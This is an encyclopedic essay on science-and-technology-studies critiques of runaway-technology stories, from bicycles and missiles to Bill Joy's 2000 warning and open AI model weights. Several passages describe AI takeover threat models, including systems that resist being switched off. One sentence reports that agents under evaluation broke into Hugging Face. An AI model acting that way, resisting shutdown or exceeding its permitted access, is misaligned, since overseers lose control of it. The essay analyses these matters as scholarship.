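# Social-constructivist critiques of runaway-technology risk narratives

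## The story of runaway machines and the scholars who question it

A runaway-technology narrative is a story in which a technology develops by its own momentum and escapes human control. Such stories are at least two centuries old and now appear in serious warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) as well as in novels. Since the 1970s, scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make and use science and technology, have objected to these stories. Most of these scholars are social constructivists of some kind, who hold that social processes help decide which technologies and knowledge claims prevail. They argue that accounts of runaway machines usually leave out the people who design, fund and profit from the machines, and often leave out the people who decide which dangers count as serious.

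That is more than one objection, and a reader can accept some of it without the rest. But the story has to come first.

### What the story contains

The story of runaway machines usually combines four ideas. The first is self-propulsion, meaning that each advance brings on the next whether or not anybody wants it. The second is a single path, along which a society can move faster or slower but which it cannot leave. The third is one-way impact, meaning that technology affects society and society adapts as best it can. The fourth is a threshold after which people can no longer stop or correct what they have made.

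In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Chandler (1995) lists the words writers use to describe runaway technology: self-controlling, self-generating, self-propelling, self-expanding. He also quotes the media critic Neil Postman, who described a "Frankenstein Syndrome" in which people build a machine for a limited purpose and then discover, to their surprise, that it "has ideas of its own".

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) fits the runaway-machine story only in part. Victor Frankenstein, a student, works obsessively on his creature, and the night it wakes is the threshold. From then on he cannot control it, and his family and friends suffer for what he did alone. But he runs away from the creature that same night, and it starts killing only after he and a series of strangers have rejected it. The novel also has no single path, since Victor begins a second creature, then changes his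 mind and tears it apart.

Self-replicating nanomachines fit much better. In this scenario, which the computer scientist Bill Joy made famous in a 2000 essay, molecule-sized machines build copies of themselves out of whatever matter is around them, and the copies do the same. Thirty-six doublings turn one machine into about 69 billion, so the threshold is the release of the first machine that can feed itself outside a laboratory. The scenario requires no malice and hardly any people. The arithmetic leaves out who would want a machine that can eat anything and who would pay for it.

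In stories of AI takeover, companies build ever more capable systems because they expect their rivals to do so anyway. The systems then take over the research that produces their successors, so the technology comes close to literally driving its own development. Eventually, a system whose goals differ from its makers' becomes able to stop them from switching it off.

This last story is no longer only fiction. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that take many actions to complete a task with little step-by-step direction, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR.

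Politicians also tell a version of this story. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary uses the example of a video lecture, "AI could wipe out the working class", which the US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. In Zachary's reading, Sanders treats AI as something that acts on society from outside, so that people can at best put up guardrails. This is a little unfair to Sanders, who also says that the technology should serve human needs and not just enrich a few multi-billionaires, and who proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Many people talk about AI both as a force of nature and as a matter of ownership.

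### The field that objected

STS grew out of several disciplines that began, in the 1960s and 1970s, to treat science as something people do together under particular conditions. Its starting points included Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions and the sociology of scientific knowledge. Sociologists in the latter field proposed to study how scientists settle disagreements as one might study how a court or a parliament does. In the mid-1980s some of them turned from science to technology. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, traces the phrase "social shaping of technology" to a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, subtitled *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*.

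The founders opposed the idea of runaway technology. In *TechnoFeminism*, Wajcman recalls that many joined with the simple polemical aim of breaking the hold of a naive technological determinism.

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own logic and drives social change. In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg separates this view into two claims. The first is that technical progress follows a single, fixed sequence of necessary stages. The second is that social institutions must adapt to the "imperatives" of whatever technology they have. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) similarly distinguish determinism as a theory of technology from determinism as a theory of society, and they treat the two quite differently.

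MacKenzie and Wajcman think determinism contains some truth as a theory of society, because technology does matter to how people live together. They reject its strong or "hard" form, in which a given machine produces a given kind of society by simple cause and effect. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. White argued that the stirrup made mounted shock combat possible by holding the rider firmly in the saddle. In his account, the horses, armour and training were so expensive that only a society organised around an elite of landed warriors could sustain such combat, and this led to feudalism. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Where feudalism did arise, it had other causes too, among them a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. These objections are compatible with weak or "soft"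 determinism, which MacKenzie and Wajcman do not reject and which treats technology as one powerful cause among several, with effects that vary with circumstances.

They concede much less about the theory of technology. They insist that technical change does not come from outside society. American and Soviet engineers, for example, both started from the German V-2 missile after the war and ended up with significantly different missiles.

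The claims that technology propels itself and follows a single path belong to determinism's theory of technology, and the claim that technology and society affect each other in only one direction, from technology to society, belongs to its theory of society. The runaway story also claims that there is a threshold past which people lose control, which is part of neither theory. Someone might hold that people chose every step towards some AI system for reasons of profit and national rivalry, that they could have chosen otherwise, and that they will still be unable to switch it off once it is running. Even a complete refutation of determinism would therefore leave open whether people can lose control of a machine, which is the frightening part of the story.

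MacKenzie and Wajcman also concede that firms in a competitive market must change their technology to survive, and that technical change is in that sense inevitable. A pessimist can use this concession, because the change may be no easier to stop for having a social cause. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) had already taken up the loss of mastery over technology as a problem for political thought.

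### Weak and strong constructivism

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey distinguishes mild from strong constructivism. Mild constructivists, of whom MacKenzie and Wajcman are his main examples, hold that social factors are among several that shape technology, and that technologies have real properties and effects, though these depend heavily on the setting. Strong constructivists think social factors are enough to explain the outcome. They explain why one design won by describing how groups interpreted it, argued about it and settled on a version, and they attribute no powers or effects to the technology itself. Brey separates actor-network theory from both because its proponents count machines and natural forces as actors alongside people.

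The strong form of constructivism rests on a methodological rule called the principle of symmetry. In the 1970s, the sociologist David Bloor proposed that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, rather than using social causes to explain only the false ones. Strong constructivists extended the rule to machines, so the analyst takes no position on whether a device really works.

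A strong constructivist who keeps to the rule therefore cannot call the runaway story false or declare that AI will never escape control. Such a scholar can only describe how people came to accept the story, and could describe in the same way how people came to accept the opposite story, that humans are safely in charge.

Brey observes that strong constructivists also have trouble with consequences that no group intended or foresaw, because if every effect of a technology comes from social choices, every effect would seem to lie within social control. This gap is awkward if one hopes to use the theory against stories about losing control. Wiebe Bijker, a leading constructivist, answers that after closure, the point at which disagreement over a design ends and people take one version for granted, they have invested so much in the artefact that they cannot easily change it. It may then look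 as though the artefact determines what society does. This seems right about established systems that people have built their habits around, but it is less obviously true of a machine that takes actions of its own.

The weak form has neither problem, and a political critic of technology needs nothing stronger. Brey points out that Feenberg, who wants ordinary people to have a say in technical design, relies only on claims that mild constructivists already make.

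### Why "constructed" does not mean "unreal"

MacKenzie and Wajcman say they preferred the word "shaping" to "construction" partly because, in ordinary English, calling someone's story a complete construction means calling it a lie. They illustrate their point with a case about bridges. James Finley, an American inventor of the early nineteenth century, wanted to earn money by licensing his suspension bridge design to local builders who knew little mathematics. To keep the calculations easy for them, he fixed the sag of the cables at between a sixth and a seventh of the span. So his business plan determined a ratio in the engineering design, but some of the bridges still fell down.

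Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, recommends asking what exactly people have constructed. He discusses a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the classification "woman refugee", rather than the obvious fact that social events drive women from their homes. Lawyers, officials, activists and the women themselves had built up this classification in Canada, and it determined who could stay. The same distinction applies to AI. Scholars can study how people put together the category "AI risk", which has its own institutes, surveys and job titles, but this is separate from studying AI systems and what they do.

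Ron Mallon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008), distinguishes causal from constitutive construction. People construct something causally when they bring it into existence, keep it in existence or control its typical properties. They construct it constitutively when it could not be that kind of thing without their concepts or practices. A cocktail party is the standard example, since part of being a cocktail party is that people take it for one. AI systems are constructions mainly in the causal sense, since a running program would keep running even if everyone stopped believing in it.

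Beliefs about AI need separate treatment. When something other than the facts has produced a belief, the person who holds it has less reason to trust it, though it may still be true. Bloor argued that social influences contribute to true beliefs too, so a critic who wants to discredit a forecast of catastrophe has to show that these influences displaced the evidence, not just that they were present.

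### Four arguments and three verdicts

The critique combines four arguments. One, the argument from social shaping, is that groups, institutions and interests influence what a technology becomes, so there is no single path. Another is the argument from power and discourse. A discourse is a shared way of speaking that determines what people can say on a subject and who counts as an expert, and critics argue that talk of catastrophic risk gives authority to the people who engage in it. Zachary notes in his Technology and Society article that warnings about AI come chiefly from self-appointed sentries and from the companies, scientists and engineers who build and sell the systems.

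The other two arguments draw mainly on the feminist scholar Donna Haraway. Her term "situated knowledge" refers to the idea that people always produce knowledge from a particular position. On this view, a forecast of the end of humanity also reflects the position of the person making it. She uses the figure of the cyborg, a being part human and part machine, to deny that there is a clean boundary between humans and machines for the machines to cross. MacKenzie and Wajcman cite her "frank pleasure" at a tomato carrying a gene from a flounder, and they do not take her for an enemy of technology, as readers sometimes do.

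An engineer who dismisses talk of cyborgs could still readily accept the argument from social shaping. A critic might conclude from any of the four arguments that a story is false, incomplete or harmful, and each conclusion needs different evidence. Hacking makes a similar point about constructionists in general. They begin by saying that something is not inevitable, and many go on to say that it is bad and that people would be better off without it, but neither claim follows from the first.

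Feenberg offers the debate over the English Factory Bill of 1844 as a case where a claim about what technology requires proved false. Factory owners believed that their machines, which were built for child workers, required child labor. Their spokesman in Parliament, Sir J. Graham, warned that shorter hours for women and children would be fatal to trade. After regulation came, factory work became more intense, children became pupils, and designers of later machines took for granted the skill and discipline that schooling produced. The case is good evidence that people overstate what technology requires of them. It is much weaker evidence about machines that might resist regulation, because looms could not.

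White's account of the stirrup is incomplete: he identified a real cause but left out others. This is a milder criticism than it sounds, because adding the missing causes of a danger can raise an estimate of it as easily as lower it. For example, adding commercial rivalry to the story of AI takeover does not make the story more reassuring.

To call the runaway-technology story harmful is to make a claim about its effect on people who believe it. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that people who think technology changes of its own accord become passive, asking how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements. Zachary worries about nearly the opposite effect. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs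 possible. The warning helped to start the Manhattan Project, a race against a German bomb programme that never became a sustained effort. Einstein later deeply regretted signing the letter, although he and Szilard had been right that uranium could be used to make such bombs.

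## How social groups shape a technology

The social-shaping argument has the most developed method of the four. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took this method from the sociology of science, along with Bloor's principle of symmetry. A historian who follows them cannot say that the modern bicycle won because it was better, since the historian must explain how people came to think it was better.

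### The bicycle and its air tyre

The method starts by identifying relevant social groups. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, quote Pinch and Bijker's definition of such a group as one whose members all attach the same meanings to an artefact. The essay *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* recommends finding these groups by looking for people who talk about the artefact in the same way. For the high-wheeled "Ordinary", or penny-farthing, of the 1870s, the groups included manufacturers, athletic young men, women who cycled, and "anti-cyclists".

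The researcher then records what each group thought was wrong or right with the machine. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a faster bicycle needed a bigger wheel, and the rider sat on top of it with a long way to fall. Women found that their skirts caught in the wheel. The "young men of means and nerve" who rode the machine saw it as a way to impress a lady. Constructivists use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how different groups can see the same artefact as solving, or causing, different problems.

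In the next stage, competing designs appear. Some manufacturers moved the small wheel to the front, others built tricycles, and Henry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 used a chain to drive the rear wheel. Some solutions were not mechanical. For example, women could wear bloomers instead of skirts that might catch. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* quotes Pinch and Bijker's description of this stage as an alternation of variation and selection. As Klein and Kleinman explain, physical constraints leave room for several workable designs, so a different one could have won.

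The last step is to explain closure, for which the air tyre is the standard example. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced it in the late 1880s to reduce vibration. Few people liked it, according to *The Social Construction*, an outline from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. It was ugly and difficult to engineer, and racing cyclists did not care about vibration. Then riders on air tyres began to win races. The tyre now solved a problem that racers did have, and the argument ended without anyone settling whether it was a good cure for vibration. This is closure by redefining the problem. In rhetorical closure, manufacturers simply announce that the problem has gone away, for instance by advertising a machine as safe. By 1898, some nineteen years after Lawson's design, cyclists took low wheels, a chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres for granted.

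The bicycle story is persuasive in showing that the design did not follow a single path. It is less persuasive in support of the rule against citing a machine's real properties to explain its success. Speed mattered only because racers cared about it, which is a social fact, but the tyre also had to be faster, and negotiation could not make it so. The bicycle also suits the method because a small workshop could build an odd design and see whether anyone bought it, so many designs competed. Where a single attempt is very expensive, fewer designs get built and there is less variation to select from.

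### Missiles that kept getting more accurate

Donald MacKenzie applied the approach to American ballistic missiles, which became increasingly accurate from 1945 onwards. People on both sides of the arms race debate treated this as a natural trend. MacKenzie interviewed the engineers and officials responsible, and *Inventing Accuracy* describes institutions with different goals.

The US Air Force wanted to hit military targets, so it paid for accuracy. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied it so eagerly that the MX missile's guidance system existed before anyone had chosen the missile for development. The Navy meant its submarine missiles for cities, where a near miss would be enough, and it actively opposed greater accuracy. Engineers also disagreed about whether to steer missiles by radio, by the stars or by inertial guidance, in which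 onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers track the missile's motion. Dietrich Schroeer (1994), in a review for the American Physical Society, notes that forceful personalities such as Draper often settled these arguments.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes trends such as the improvement in missile accuracy as self-fulfilling prophecies. Some people thought accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a government to strike first. But these people assumed that accuracy would improve whatever they did, so they did not oppose it, and the lack of opposition helped it improve.

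MacKenzie's clearest example of the mechanism comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry expected speeds to rise by a fixed factor, such as ten times every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert told the designer that better chips would give him a factor of about four, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once. Designers also had little reason to beat the forecast, since a still faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

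Belief alone does not keep a trend going. MacKenzie cites the failed prophecy, common in the 1960s, that airliners would keep getting faster. Schroeer accepts that missile accuracy was not inevitable, but he thinks institutions still find a "sweet and beautiful" technology hard to resist. As the Navy's missiles gained range, he argues, they needed better guidance just to stay as accurate as before, so the Navy ended up buying a kind of technology it had resisted. This seems right, and it limits how far MacKenzie's study supports critics of runaway-technology stories. The study is good evidence that a trend needs people to fund it, but those people may have reasons to keep funding it, such as competition, that none of them can remove alone.

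MacKenzie also describes beliefs that can help make themselves false. Confidence that a computer system is safe seems to have contributed to accidents, and a healthy fear of the system may help prevent them. Runaway stories usually claim that the machine is dangerous, which may be self-defeating in the same way, and that nobody can stop it, which may be self-fulfilling.

### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

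In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could to some extent be uninvented, contrary to what people commonly say. They rely on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and copy it "by impersonal means, such as in written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, such as riding a bicycle. It passes from person to person and can die out. If designers stopped work for perhaps two generations, the documents would survive but the skill might not, and anyone who wanted a bomb would in part have to invent it again.

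Their evidence begins at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially complete, and the physicist Robert Serber explained it to new recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the rest would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan was for eighteen scientists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because its physicists had to learn to shape plutonium, cast explosives without bubbles or cracks, and set off a shell of explosive at every point almost simultaneously.

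MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Their interviewees' computer programs had up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. They said a new designer took five years to become useful. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found he could not.

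Iraq is the most recent of their cases. From the mid-1970s its government searched the open literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. Its designers had drawn up at least five designs, none of them practical, and the core they were considering was so close to exploding that one inspector reported not wanting to be around if it fell off a desk. Analysts blamed a lack of skilled personnel, but Iraq was also short of bomb material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

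An American experiment of the 1960s seems to count against the argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and allowed them only unclassified information, from which they produced a design. Explicit knowledge evidently helps a great deal in designing a bomb on paper, though the three never had to cast any explosives.

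MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that anyone starting again would at least know that a bomb is possible, and that the nuclear power industry and the makers of armour-piercing weapons would keep related skills alive. They also accept that a crude bomb might need much less skill than any government's programme has used; the former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor once proposed building part of one from two kitchen mixing bowls. They therefore claim only that rebuilding an arsenal after a long gap would take enough time and effort that inspectors might notice, especially if governments also kept control of the uranium and plutonium. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops this idea into a programme for unmaking the whole weapons complex, including its materials, institutions and meanings as well as its skills.

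Much less of this carries over to AI. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in a computer file. Someone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. Copying the file reproduces the model, whereas someone with a bomb's blueprint still has to build the bomb. Two generations without AI research would therefore not uninvent a model whose file had survived.

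The argument is stronger for models that nobody has trained yet. Running a large training programme probably takes much unwritten judgement about which data to use and which warning signs to worry about, and a long pause might let that judgement decay. Advanced chips could serve the same purpose as uranium, as a scarce material that governments can count. But neural networks learn from examples, so training can store in a file skills that nobody has managed to write down, a complication that bomb designers never faced. AI agents that can finish a day's software work already hold some of a programmer's know-how, which anyone with the file can copy. If agents also learn to train new models, anyone who copies the file will get that skill too, and inspectors will have little delay left to use.

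### Who should have the weights?

Whether to publish a model's weights is a real choice, and developers have made it differently, so it suits Pinch and Bijker's method.

A company that sells access to its model over the internet regards the weights as a trade secret. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, has seen free weights as a way to avoid depending on a rival's model. Academic researchers regard the weights as a scientific instrument, because they need them to study the inside of a model. A hospital may want a model that runs on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building. People who worry about misuse see the weights as a file that nobody can recall, with safeguards that a user can remove by further training.

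These groups have tried several designs. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, to watch for misuse. In 2022 a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers trained the model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published it under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the file online. That July Meta gave the next version to almost anyone who accepted its licence. Developers who publish weights now rarely do so in stages, and companies rather than public collaborations now train most of the open models that people use.

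Companies have achieved some rhetorical closure, for example by calling a model "open source" while keeping its training data private. As with the air tyre, a new problem has also pushed aside an old one, misuse, which nobody had solved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model, R1. Many American officials and executives then began to ask whose models the rest of the world would build on. That July a US government plan encouraged developers to publish open models, and in August OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

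The exercise makes it hard to believe that technical logic decided the matter, but it does not help anyone judge how dangerous a published model is. The model will do the same things for anyone who runs it, even if groups disagree about what it means, and judging how harmful those things might be requires testing the model.

### Winner's objections

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), adapted from a presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that constructivists left out most of what matters about technology. They had opened the black box, he wrote, but "the box they reveal is still a remarkably hollow one" (quoted on AcaWiki).

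Winner complained that constructivists explain where a technology came from but say little about how it affects people afterwards. They study only the groups that had a part in the design. With open image models, this would leave out women whose faces strangers paste into pornographic images, and who had no part in deciding whether to release the model weights. Their analysis is also superficial, in his view, because they describe what each group wanted without asking what deeper cultural or economic forces made it want that, or whether the technology has a dynamic of its own. He also objected that they refuse to say whether any of this is good or bad.

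Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replies that Winner has mistaken a rule of method for a moral attitude. Constructivists decline to explain a machine's success by its efficiency, but this does not commit them to thinking all machines are equally acceptable. He says their concepts can reveal which options never reached the agenda, and that they recognise that some groups have much more power than others. He wants to study a technology's consequences together with its design process, so that people can steer it while it is still taking shape. He also does not think weaker groups need a philosopher's moral guidance. In his view, they usually know their own interests quite well but lack the means to act on them.

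Aibar concedes that constructivists had shown too little explicit concern for politics. He is less convincing when he argues that democratic control has no privileged moment, because people can always reopen a settled design if they put in enough work. That may be true of bicycles, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, even if it changes its policy for the next model. The privileged moment for democratic control of those weights is therefore before their release.

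Both men treat constructivism as a single position. Brey works through the objections more carefully, and readers can tell from his analysis which versions of constructivism each one applies to. In the table, a technological frame is the knowledge, goals and values that a group brings to a technology, and a script is the set of expectations about users that designers build into it.

| Winner's objection | Strong constructivism | Mild constructivism | Actor-network theory |
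|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of consequences | Serious: effects count only as changes in groups' frames | Partly fair: machines have real effects, but few studies look at them | Partly fair: machines act and can have unintended effects, but most studies concern how networks form |
| Neglect of excluded groups | A gap that studies of those groups' frames can fill | A gap that a researcher can fill by asking whom a design suppresses | A gap that studies of scripts can fill |
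| Neglect of deeper forces and of technology's own dynamic | Serious: unintended effects are hard to explain | Weaker: non-social causes are allowed | Weaker: machines and natural forces count as causes |
| No moral stand | Serious: the rule of symmetry forbids one | Avoidable: a researcher can drop the rule | Avoidable: others can draw moral conclusions from the studies |

Brey thinks most of these criticisms are about narrow scope. Constructivists aim to explain how technologies change, and they can do that without judging the results. But he doubts that their studies will help the powerless simply by showing that things could have been otherwise. Powerful groups can read the same studies, and he cites examples of this from Sheila Jasanoff's work.

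Only the objection about deeper forces and technology's own dynamic challenges the method itself, and it matters most for stories about losing control. Bijker's treatment of a technology's effects shows the difficulty. Brey illustrates it with the fluorescent lamp. Once the groups involved had settled on a bright daylight lamp, they had to take up new theories, goals and practices, and Bijker counts those changes as the lamp's social impact. This approach works well enough for a lamp but badly for an accident that MacKenzie describes. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired, apparently because its radar software contained an error of 0.0001 percent in how it represented time. No group had wanted that error or negotiated over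 it, and the soldiers' ideas about the Patriot made no difference to whether it fired. A sociologist could still explain why the new software reached Dhahran a day late, when engineers had already found and corrected the error.

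## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the reply to it

In 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a warning about machines that did not exist yet. It appeared in Wired, a magazine that had praised digital technology for years. That April two researchers replied with much the same argument that sociologists had made about existing technologies such as the bicycle and the ballistic missile. Both Joy and his critics made forecasts, and enough time has passed to check them.

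### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics pose a danger that earlier weapons did not, because a single microbe, nanomachine or robot can copy itself many times. A nuclear weapon also requires rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy thought that knowledge alone would let a small group misuse the newer technologies. Companies were developing them for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible, so there was no obvious moment to stop.

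Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. Nanotechnologists call the runaway version of these machines "grey goo". He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. His main worry about genetics was the narrow one that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory would release an engineered plague.

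Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He cited as precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international convention that followed in 1972. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists prepared to blow the whistle, and he admitted that people would lose some privacy. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

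### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at the University of California, Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of technological tunnel vision, meaning that he looked at the technology in isolation from everything else that acts on it. Most of the detail is in the longer version they published a year later, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001).

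Their main example of tunnel vision is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, and that families would also own a nuclear rocket, which they would mostly prefer. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American reactors by the end of the century, but there were only about 100 by then.

Brown and Duguid also complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Langer conceded that nobody had worked out any of his inventions, but considered the remaining difficulties matters of detail. Joy similarly wrote that it was "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a whole species of them.

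They argue that technology and society shape each other, as MacKenzie and Wajcman also hold. Gunpowder and the printing press changed societies, while courts, markets, governments and protest movements changed how people used them. In 2001 they applied this argument to replication, using the example of a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading over the seabed off France and California. It could spread only because it had found a welcoming habitat without predators. People can change the habitat of anything that copies itself, as they did when they used hand-washing and sanitary codes against disease. This is the reply's strongest answer to Joy because it concerns the copying itself.

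Finally, they argued that a warning can prove wrong because people act on it. Their examples in 2000 were Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow food, and H. G. Wells, who thought technology would outrun society and crush it. They wrote that Malthus and Wells both helped to prevent the futures each had thought certain.

These are poor examples. A warning defeats itself only if it leads people to prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Malthus's warning did not cause farmers to raise their yields. Wells wrote before two world wars, so it is not obvious that his prophecy failed. Brown and Duguid seem to have had doubts of their own, because the 2001 version treats Malthus as just a bad forecaster. He had expected population to grow 256-fold by 2000 while food grew ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, food production kept up, and in the meantime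 his sums had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. The 2001 version's new example of a self-defeating prophet is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos during the war and later warned about nuclear weapons. He is a better choice, but his warning only half succeeded. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, but the plan for international control that he helped to draft failed, and the arms race went ahead.

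Brown and Duguid treated Joy's story as false, incomplete and harmful because it made people too gloomy to look for ways to restrain technology. The charge of incompleteness is only partly fair. Joy did discuss social forces that push a technology forward. He blamed global capitalism and competition, and he described how the Manhattan Project continued after Germany had surrendered. But he overlooked most of the social forces that hold a technology back. Brown and Duguid also wrote as though relinquishment meant only that individual scientists would refuse to do the work, when Joy had asked for treaties and inspectors as well.

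### Reactors and crops

Brown and Duguid credited protesters, regulators, treaties and the frightened neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island with slowing nuclear power to a crawl. There is good evidence for part of this. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in nuclear plants dropped immediately and permanently after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, mainly in democracies. Some of the opposition came from people with an interest in coal or oil. After the accident, but not before, American politicians who took more fossil-fuel money voted more often against nuclear power, and British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the extra air pollution caused by the slowdown has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.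 They warn against taking the number literally, and it doesn't count any meltdowns avoided, but it suggests that a society can succeed in slowing a technology and still be unwise to do so.

There are rival explanations. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, points out that new building had been declining since 1975, before either accident, and that nuclear power was never competitive on cost. Research described by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, suggests that by the 1990s the industry had run out of large, rich countries with fast-growing demand for electricity. But politics and cost are hard to separate. According to AEI, an American think tank, US reactors took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s, and the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, while French costs rose more modestly. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power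 Plants* (2020) found that local politics in the United States was associated with the cost and building time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants. Much of the effect of opposition probably came from making reactors slower and more expensive to build.

Public opposition has restrained nuclear power in some places and not in others. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* gives record output for 2025, although reactors' share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent. Construction began on eleven reactors that year, nine in China and two in Russia. Political decisions closed four others, yet 38 countries have now endorsed a goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. This weakens the hope that public opposition in democracies will restrain a technology that other countries also want.

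Genetically modified crops have done much better than Brown and Duguid's account suggested they would. They described boycotts, protests in poor countries and a suspended sterile-seed programme, and in 2001 they quoted a supporter who thought food biotechnology was dead. In 2025 farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). Engineered varieties made up 25 percent of American corn in 2000, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and now make up more than 90 percent. ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) puts developing countries' share of the planted area at 57 percent in 2024.

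Resistance did affect where these crops grow and which ones farmers can buy, but it did not stop the technology. Inf'OGM, an outlet critical of the technology, notes that four countries grow 85 percent of the total and that four crops account for over 99 percent of what those countries grow. The European Union still has strict rules. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that a regulation the parliament approved in June 2026 eases them for plants whose changes could have come from ordinary breeding, but that member states may continue to ban cultivation of the rest. Brown and Duguid gave too much weight to one very bad year for the industry, which is close to the counting habit they had criticised in others.

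The crops are also irrelevant to what Joy said was his main fear, a plague, because a boycott works only on somebody who wants customers. Brown and Duguid gave a better answer in 2001, when they observed that biology laboratories are closely connected and monitor one another. This should help against carelessness, but it helps less against a government that hides its laboratories, as the Soviet government did.

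### Eighteen atoms

Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology, and Joy was wrong. They thought useful systems were probably decades away, and 26 years later chemists are placing carbon atoms two at a time. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) start with molecules that stand upright on a silicon surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms. They move a flat silicon chip towards one molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the pair bonds to a prepared spot on the chip, then pull the chip away. They do this at four degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern is an X of 18 carbon atoms.

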